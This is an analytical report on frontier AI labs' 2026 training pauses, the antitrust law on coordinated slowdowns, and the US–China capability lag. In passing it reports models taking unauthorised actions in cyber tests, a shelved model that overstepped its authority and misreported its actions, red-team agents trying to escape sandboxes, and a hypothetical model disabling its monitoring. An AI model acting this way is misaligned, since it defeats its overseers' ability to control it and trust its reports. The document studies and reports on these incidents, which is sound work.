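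OpenAI announced the pause five days after it started and the restart three weeks after it happened. Anyone who relied on the announcements would have thought that training had stopped for four weeks. A rival considering whether to match the pause would have had no way of knowing that OpenAI was already training again.

The company does seem to have used the pause to improve its security. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and staff fixed the previously unknown flaws that the agents found. However, nobody outside the company decided whether the fixes were good enough for training to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year.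 OpenAI told them that it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the internet. The company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

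Jain described this as a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks, but such a model is also more likely to continue without permission. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* relays the Wall Street Journal's judgement that major developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds. The decision was notable for that reason, but it concerned a product and didn't stop research inside the company.

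### Anthropic's two slowdowns

Anthropic announced its first slowdown on 31 August, after its models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier RL environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks, and paused new product features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their usual work.

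A condition like this is better than a fixed date because it requires a team to take more time if it needs it. It would be better still if someone other than Anthropic judged whether the team had met the condition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, raised a similar concern about both companies. He told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step, but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing, which would mean the companies had gained time but not yet made the best use of it.

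In the second slowdown, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January because it had raised the standard it wanted to meet first and had not yet met it. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei stressed that the company had no credible concern that one had occurred, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Freedom Bunker adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

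Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists the work that is supposed to fill the delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders, on top of the dozens it had already moved. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make their weights harder to steal. It has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Before it uses a significant algorithmic advance in training, it is also assessing whether the advance would make a model less safe or harder to monitor.

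Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Researchers test new algorithms in small experiments before using them in a large run, so a model that starts training in January may use better methods than one that started in November would have. In that case, Anthropic would lose less than six weeks of progress. But moving more than 100 people out of their usual work would slow this research, since some of them would have been running those experiments. It is unclear which effect is larger, and Anthropic has published nothing that would settle the question.

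### What the other developers did

Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, and Google says it ranks first on an index of coding agents, Freedom Bunker reports. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

The dates don't fit well with the idea that Google exploited its rivals' restraint. OpenAI had been training again for about two weeks when the first of these models appeared, and Anthropic's pretraining delay began only in November. A frontier model takes months to build, so Google must have done most of the work before either pause. The releases do show that customers had an alternative and that Google didn't feel obliged to wait for other labs.

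Chinese developers didn't wait either. Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K2 in July 2025, on the same day that Altman announced the delay to OpenAI's open-weight model. According to Liberal.gr, Kimi K2 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding benchmarks. Developers who wanted an open-weight model could use Moonshot's instead of waiting for OpenAI's. Moonshot published a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026.

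Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Google, xAI and DeepSeek haven't announced a comparable stop to training. They may have delayed something without saying so, since labs don't have to report delays to internal runs. In September, Musk backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and he had also signed the letter in 2023.

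OpenAI and Anthropic kept launching products between their pauses. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both continued to release advanced models after their leaders called for a slowdown.

This record bears on what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that when one company adopts a responsible practice, others copy it because they want the same recruits, customers and press coverage. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

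Companies may well copy a rival that publishes a risk assessment, because they give up fairly little by doing so. They give up more by copying a pause, and a rival's pause also gives them a new reason to carry on, because they can gain ground. Anthropic did announce its summer slowdown 13 days after OpenAI announced one, but each company was reacting to incidents with its own models, so Anthropic was not necessarily copying OpenAI. Google had the clearest opportunity to follow an example in the autumn, but it launched four models.

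Labs also find it hard to copy safety practices they can't see. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In the cooperation model, that uncertainty lowers *p*, the probability a company assigns to the other company holding back.

### Did the pauses matter?

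Events in 2026 give some support to the view that labs could halt progress. OpenAI turned off RL on its newest models twice, for about 25 days in total, and Anthropic postponed its most important scheduled training run even though no accident had forced it to. Neither company collapsed, and neither needed a law or anyone else's permission to act. These cases show that competition does not make every stop impossible.

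It's a long way from there to a halt. The longest of these stops to training is a matter of weeks, and every one left other research running. A company with plenty of money and an existing range of products can easily get through six weeks without pretraining. After a year without a better model, it might have lost customers, staff and investors to whichever lab carried on. Nor has any lab yet stopped together with its rivals under a binding rule, so there's no evidence about whether such a rule would hold. (Whether the labs may even agree on one is partly a matter of competition law.)

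Häggström thinks the delays are far too small to matter. His arithmetic concerned Anthropic's 14-day waits, but the objection also applies to the longer six-week delay. Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That gap is a good measure of how much the delay could set Anthropic back against its competitors, but it also limits how far the company can slow the frontier alone. Meanwhile, Anthropic's research is continuing, and Google says one of its models already leads on at least one index.

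The delay could still be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow progress at the frontier. If Anthropic's next model is harder to steal and easier to monitor, that model poses less risk, whatever Google does. Häggström's objection is stronger against the claim that these pauses give the world more time than against the claim that they make particular models safer.

Häggström wants Anthropic to go much further. He objects that Amodei recommends longer waits for the industry but won't adopt them without assurance that competitors will do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander argued against SURA in an essay in autumn 2026, and Vitalik Buterin and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended it in replies.

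Even if a pause caused only a short direct delay, a company that announced it was giving up billions in revenue because it considered its own product too dangerous might persuade governments to act, and perhaps make rivals reconsider. The pauses so far don't show whether this would work, because none of the companies made such an announcement. Each said development would continue once it had improved its safeguards.

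On the other hand, a lab that stops gives up its influence over how others build AI, and the risk could rise if a less careful company takes its place. Which consideration matters more depends on how much governments would do in response. In its February reasoning, Anthropic gave little weight to a government response, and Häggström's principle doesn't depend on one. A better argument for either side would need some estimate of how much governments would do.

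### Safety or strategy

Some critics suspect that the companies pause because it is good for business. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been moving towards stock-market listings, and a pause could help with one. It implies that the company's next model is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. It may also reassure them that the company won't end up in court over an accident soon after they buy shares. And it supports the case for regulation that a rich company can afford more easily than a small one.

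Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, presses the last of these points. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that regulation aimed at labs with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. He runs an AI company, so he has an interest too. His complaint is also more about the laws Amodei proposes than about the pause, and a lab could sincerely delay its own training while lobbying for a law that benefits it.

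Commercial motives don't easily explain some of the details. Companies preparing to sell shares don't usually want to announce that their agents have broken into other people's systems, or that their newest product misreports what it has done. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, where it would normally have wanted to show something new. It gave up a planned October launch, and Google began rolling out the Gemini 4 models in the middle of that month.

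Some of the other pauses would have been much easier to justify to a shareholder. After a security breach, any company has to fix the vulnerability before continuing, if only to protect its customers and trade secrets. Anthropic's restricted clusters guard against rivals and thieves as well as misbehaving models. In those cases the safe choice was also the profitable one, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if safety and profit conflicted. A long pause while a competitor was winning the company's customers would be much stronger evidence, but neither company has tried one yet.

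## Whether competing labs may lawfully agree to slow down

A lab that pauses on its own breaks no competition law, but two rival labs that agree to pause together may well break one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Each of those takes at least two independent parties, so section 1 doesn't reach a company that decides for itself to train or sell less. (Section 2 does cover companies acting alone, but mainly those that win or keep a monopoly by shutting others out. A lab that slows down does its rivals a favour.)

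The standard example of an output restriction is oil producers agreeing to pump less so that each barrel costs more. Labs that agreed to slow down might not raise prices, but subscribers would pay the same monthly fee for a weaker model than competition would have produced. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could therefore treat such an agreement as an output restriction, since the term can cover the quality and pace of production as well as the quantity.

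### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing and bid rigging, harm competition so reliably that courts treat them as illegal per se. A plaintiff has to prove the companies made the agreement, but not that it damaged the market, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits. The Justice Department can also prosecute such agreements as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for the people involved. An output restriction belongs in this category if it is "naked", meaning that limiting competition is the only thing the companies are doing together.

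Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by asking whether the agreement does more harm than good to competition. The plaintiff has to show substantial harm in some market. The companies can respond by showing a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the court's choice of test matters a great deal.

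A restriction that would be illegal on its own can escape the per se rule if it is ancillary, meaning that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs it. For example, two drug companies developing a medicine together may promise not to work on a competing version in the meantime, because neither would share its research otherwise.

Good intentions don't help much under either test. Lawyers in Washington, DC, jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, arguing that better pay would mean better representation. In 1990 the Supreme Court held their boycott illegal per se. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour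 of competition.

The labs' best reason for slowing down is that it might prevent a catastrophe, but a court that follows the engineers' case may decline to consider that reason at all. An antitrust specialist quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the court should decline. The specialist argues that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that if safety were considered, other social goals soon would be too.

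### Three agreements a lab might sign

**Sharing safety test results.** If labs told one another which attacks get past their safeguards, or that a model had learned to switch off its monitoring, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the labs would probably win. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the agencies had in mind technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or business plans.

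Safety findings in AI test results are hard to separate from commercially sensitive information. A rival that read a full report on an unreleased model would learn how capable the model is and roughly when it will be ready. The labs could reduce this problem by sending full reports to an independent evaluator, who would pass on only the findings that others needed for safety.

**A common safety standard that happens to delay releases.** The labs might agree not to release a model until it has passed certain tests. This could delay a launch by months, but each lab would still decide what to build, and a lab that got better at safety could pass sooner. The rule of reason would probably apply here too, if the standard was sound and the process fair. In *Allied Tube* (1988), steel producers had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic electrical conduit out of a safety code,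 and the Supreme Court let a maker of plastic conduit recover damages. An AI standard would be open to a similar challenge if the leading labs wrote tests that no open-weight model could pass, or that only companies with their budgets could afford.

Agreeing to a fixed wait is legally riskier than agreeing to a test. If labs jointly adopted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, each lab would have to wait that long however good its safety work was. Their best defense would be to show that the evaluation takes that long, which would make the wait ancillary to the evaluation.

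Suppose the labs agree to an explicit cap on capability gains, such as raising their scores on some index by no more than ten points a year. They would be limiting how much each can improve its product, without a joint project that requires the limit. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court had classified as a naked restraint. A simultaneous six-week pause would have much the same problem, as would agreed limits on training compute or on using AI to improve AI, which restrict inputs to the same product.

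The labs would have one decent argument against per se treatment. The Supreme Court has told judges to reserve it for practices they have enough experience with to be sure the practices are nearly always harmful, and no court has ruled on a cap on AI capability. But if the labs won that argument, the court would still judge their agreement under the rule of reason, where the engineers' case would again count against them.

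### The carmakers' precedents

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on how well to clean diesel exhaust. Their cars neutralised nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue, and a larger tank lets a car inject more between refills and so clean its exhaust better. Between 2009 and 2014 the carmakers settled on tank sizes and refill ranges, and each assured the others that it wouldn't try to clean better than the law required. Daimler would have owed about €727 million, but it escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.

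The case was the first in which the European Commission found a cartel in an agreement purely about technical development. The companies had not fixed prices or divided up customers. The same reasoning could apply to labs that sell in Europe, wherever they are based.

The carmakers held back technology that would have made their cars less harmful, whereas the labs would be holding back technology they believe is dangerous. This moral difference is large and could matter legally in Europe. EU law exempts a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place. A testing standard might meet those conditions, but a cap on progress would struggle to meet at least the first. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' work on a common filler neck, quality standards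 for AdBlue, and shared dosing software. It distinguished shared technical work from a joint limit on performance, much as US lawyers do for AI.

In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing to install new devices only on a uniform date. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the claim, but the case shows that the department has long seen joint delay of technology as an antitrust matter.

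### The request for an exemption

Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay. He asked the government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). A waiver that covered only conversations would let the labs discuss a slowdown, but they could still break the law by agreeing to one.

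Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. He is clearly right about some of Amodei's plan, since each lab can invite outside evaluators into its offices without consulting a competitor.

Current and former antitrust officials were skeptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He worries that the leading labs would help write rules that newcomers can't meet, while an exemption protected them from a challenge. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought current law allowed enough room for safety work and offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter,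 a former head of that division, argued that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

None of them said that the labs may agree on a slowdown. Kanter's argument works well for threat reports and joint testing, but it doesn't help a lab that wants to sign a cap, because the dispute is about whether a cap counts as legitimate collaboration. Officials can truthfully say that safety work needs no exemption and still regard a joint slowdown as a cartel.

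Some people outside the agencies share Ferguson's suspicion. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they favour structured safety talks. Most of the Chamber's contributors also opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. At least one was willing to accept an exemption, arguing that competition will gradually erode unless any explicit coordination requires special permission.

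The labs have a better case than this reception suggests, at least for a narrow exemption. An agency's promise not to sue doesn't stop anyone else from suing. After the 2014 statement on cyber threats, companies could have relied on the agencies' assurance, but Congress still passed an antitrust exemption for sharing threat information the following year, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

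### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name for Musk's xAI) in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement largely in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each endorsed Amodei's proposals within hours. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs said that competition made it too hard for any one company to slow down alone (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026). The plaintiffs object to a joint decision, which in the complaint's words "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted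 in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). They don't object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking the government for regulation or even an exemption.

The plaintiffs have to show that the labs made an agreement. Companies can collude through public statements, and the FTC has acted against executives who tried to. But under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Miller (2026), a lawyer, notes that the other chief executives endorsed "variations" of Amodei's idea, so it's hard to say what terms they could have agreed on. Altman's one firm commitment was to admit independent evaluators. Amodei was also asking for permission to hold discussions, which suggests he didn't think the labs had already made a deal.

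Harm may be even harder to prove. A private plaintiff who wants damages must show a loss of their own, even if the agreement was illegal per se. The subscribers say that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but to put a figure on that loss they would need to know how good Claude or Gemini would have been otherwise. The alleged agreement was six days old when they sued, and Google has released four frontier models since then. Anthropic's delay to pretraining looks more like the harm they describe, but Anthropic announced it alone and gave its own reasons. The plaintiffs might do better to seek an order against a future agreement, which would require them to show only a threatened loss.

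The case has not got far enough to test any of this. In late October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to split off the claims against it and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By mid-November, the judge had refused to let the company separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). By early December, no ruling had been reported on whether the complaint describes an illegal agreement.

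Even a weak suit can discourage labs from signing anything, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust case normally receive three times their losses. Suppose that a proven slowdown cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for six months. Their loss would be $120 million, and the court would award $360 million. (These numbers are invented, but the tripling is real.)

### Lawful routes to a joint slowdown

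The labs have several ways to lower their legal risk, but most of them protect safety work much better than they protect a slowdown:

| Route | Protection from federal enforcers | Protection from private suits | Would it cover a cap on capability gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Strong in practice | None | Very unlikely |
| Agency guidance | Good, if the conduct fits | Some persuasive weight in court | Unlikely |
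| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantees the rule of reason | Single damages instead of triple | No |
| Statutory exemption | Full, within its terms | Full, within its terms | Only if Congress includes it |
| Law that imposes a slowdown | No agreement needed | No agreement needed | Yes |

Companies can request a business review by describing a plan to the Justice Department before they carry it out. The department then states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. It can change its mind later, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue regardless. A business review would suit a joint testing programme well. The labs could also use one to learn which kinds of agreement the department is likely to challenge, for instance by asking about an agreed delay tied to an evaluation.

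The department was considering new guidance on AI safety in September. In mid-November the Chamber's contributors were still saying that the agencies should provide guidance, which suggests that none had appeared. The agencies left a gap when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act could protect a joint alignment laboratory, but not a promise by the partners to slow their other research. The Act requires courts to judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government of the venture within 90 days owe only single damages, rather than treble, if they lose an antitrust suit. But it doesn't protect agreements that restrict the partners' research outside the venture, unless the restriction is needed to stop them from misusing the venture's secrets.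 The Act also covers organisations that develop standards, but it doesn't extend that protection to the companies taking part.

Government mediation, which Amodei suggested, would not by itself make an agreement to slow down lawful either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this did not make them immune, because only Congress could grant immunity.

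Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it for an AI slowdown would strain its purpose, because the agreements must serve national defence and usually aim to increase production.

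Members of Congress have also tried to write a new exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Congressional Record lists an amendment on AI security risks from Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, which the Senate ordered to "lie on the table" (it was available for debate, but the Senate had not voted on it). In the House, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* went further in June. It proposed to protect both sharing information about AI security risks and coordinating strategies to reduce those risks through delay.

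*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December lawmakers were still arguing over what to put in the year-end defence bill, so no exemption had become law through it by then. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

If Congress required a slowdown, the labs wouldn't need to agree on one, because each would be obeying the law. They may also lobby together for such a law, even though they could not lawfully set the same limit among themselves. Courts protect joint lobbying even when the companies want a rule that would reduce competition.

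Anthropic has begun to lobby for a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a particular model that posed an extreme and near-term risk, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. The bill would not cap the pace of the whole industry. No federal proposal for mandatory AI safety rules had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of such rules uncertain.

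A court order could have a similar effect. In November, non-profits led by the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company to make them stop developing more powerful systems, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de 5 büyük teknoloji şirketine yapay zekanın güvenlik riskleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. If a judge ordered all five to stop, section 1 would be no obstacle because they would be following a court order rather than an agreement among themselves. But the non-profits would first have to persuade a judge that the danger justifies stopping an industry, which would be difficult.

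## What would continue if the leading US labs stopped

An American law or court order would bind only developers under US jurisdiction. If it stopped all the leading US labs, the most capable developers still training new models would be Chinese. The frontier would not advance until they caught up. How long that took would depend on how far behind they started and how fast they could progress once the US labs were no longer moving ahead of them.

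### How far behind the followers are

Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. The general figures below combine many benchmarks. The cyber figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

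| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind US models, general capability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

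(A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the two kinds of comparison overlap a lot.)

Epoch calculated the four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous, because the open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in just 5% of statistical resamplings. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the older model's, the lag rose to six months.

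The measured lag also depends on which older model the follower is compared with, since labs release models in steps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three options, which give different lags in Epoch's data. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. It was eight months behind GPT-5, which it had passed (150.0), five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which it hadn't (153.5), and about seven months behind if progress between the two was smooth.

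The real gap is probably wider than these figures. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its data are imperfect and poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the difference. The comparison also leaves out the stronger models that closed labs have not released.

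AISI tested models' hacking ability by giving them 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw, and by having them attack simulated company networks. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from February. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

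Two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched only the models from before that jump, so a four-month lag could grow much longer if followers found the jump hard to repeat. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still fell well short of the latest closed models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months is consistent with a widening gap, but Epoch and AISI use different tests.

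A lag of several months is consistent with reports that make the gap sound much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a finding by Stanford's AI Index that the top US and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. Scores bunch together when models have nearly mastered a test, and even on a harder test a small difference can represent months of work.

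Seven months is a reasonable estimate of how far Chinese labs are behind the models US labs have released. If only Anthropic and OpenAI stopped, the relevant lag would be Google's, which is much shorter.

In his September essay, Amodei also worries that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, a figure that is not an estimate of China's lag. If he was right, and all US labs had stopped that month while developers seven months behind carried on at the old pace, such a swarm would have become possible after 13 to 19 months instead.

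### Whether they could keep up the pace

Labs that follow a leader have an easier job because they know a capability is possible, can often read or guess how the leader achieved it, and can skip many of the experiments that failed. If the US labs stopped, their published methods would still be available, but someone else would have to discover the next ones. Chinese labs can make some of these discoveries. DeepSeek, for example, has published original techniques for training and running large models cheaply, and American researchers have studied them closely.

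How much these labs depend on distilling their rivals' models is harder to tell. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* reports Anthropic's claim that the labs "have remained close" by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling US models on a large scale. Anthropic competes with these labs and lobbies for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. But it also has direct evidence of how people use its own models, and it said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude.

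The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on cyber exploits. US models refuse many requests to attack software, so a lab that trains on their outputs may have fewer answers to copy. Alternatively, Moonshot may have spent less on training for that skill. If distillation is the explanation, Chinese labs rely on the leading US labs more than general benchmarks indicate, and would slow down more if those labs stopped.

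Suppose Chinese labs are seven months behind and would go at half speed on their own. They would need 14 months to reach the level at which the US labs stopped. After that, progress that used to take one year would take them two. If the US labs kept selling their existing models, Chinese labs could keep distilling them and would probably reach that level sooner. A halt that also withdrew the best models from sale would delay Chinese labs longer, but it would hurt the US labs' customers much more.

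**Chips**

Chips are probably the scarcest input for Chinese labs. US export controls prohibit the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "Money has never been the problem" and that the problem was bans on chip shipments. But a hedge fund backs DeepSeek, so other start-ups may have less money. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan describes Chinese labs as short of both compute and capital.

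Chinese chip makers can't yet replace the supply of US-designed chips. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its main AI chips this year. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates that this is less than 1% of the output of US-designed chips after adjusting for quality.

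Both sources favour stricter controls, and the Foundation is an advocacy group. Feith also warns that smuggling and loopholes may have let vast quantities of advanced US technology reach China. If so, Chinese labs have more compute than Huawei's output implies, and the weakness of Chinese chips is a less reliable guide to how fast those labs could advance without the US labs.

The Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November by restricting Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, where they can rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the most advanced chip they may buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own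 chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump acknowledged the usual objection to the controls, saying that if the United States doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". China probably would in the long run, but that doesn't help a Chinese lab that wants to train a larger model next year.

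Export controls would matter more during a US halt than they do now. If the American labs stopped buying chips, Nvidia would have a huge surplus and a strong reason to find other customers. Prices would fall, smugglers would find chips easier to get, and developers in countries outside the controls could buy them legally. Relaxing export controls in the same year as the halt would therefore undo much of the delay.

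**Motive**

In testimony to a US commission on relations with China, Lohn (2026) argues that American companies want the most capable model regardless of cost, in the hope of reaching AGI. Chinese companies, he says, want the widest reach and offer free models that are good enough for many uses. If he is right, perhaps no one in China would be eager to pay for expensive frontier work if the US labs stopped. But Chinese companies may have chosen reach partly because they couldn't build the most capable models, and a US halt would give them the chance to do so.

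### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

A government enforcing a halt would probably limit training compute, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge research. Such a limit weakens over time because researchers keep finding better architectures, training methods and data, which reduce the compute developers need to reach a given level of capability.

In Epoch's data, for example, GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher on Epoch's index and took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth as many.

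If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer at the compute limit can do what would have taken rᵗ times as much compute at the start. After two years, that is 9 times as much if r is 3 and 256 times as much if r is 16. Depending on r, the same limit could therefore hold back a generation of models for several years or stop very little after two.

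The lower rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction per year. The uncertainty range is roughly twofold to fivefold per year. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold per year.

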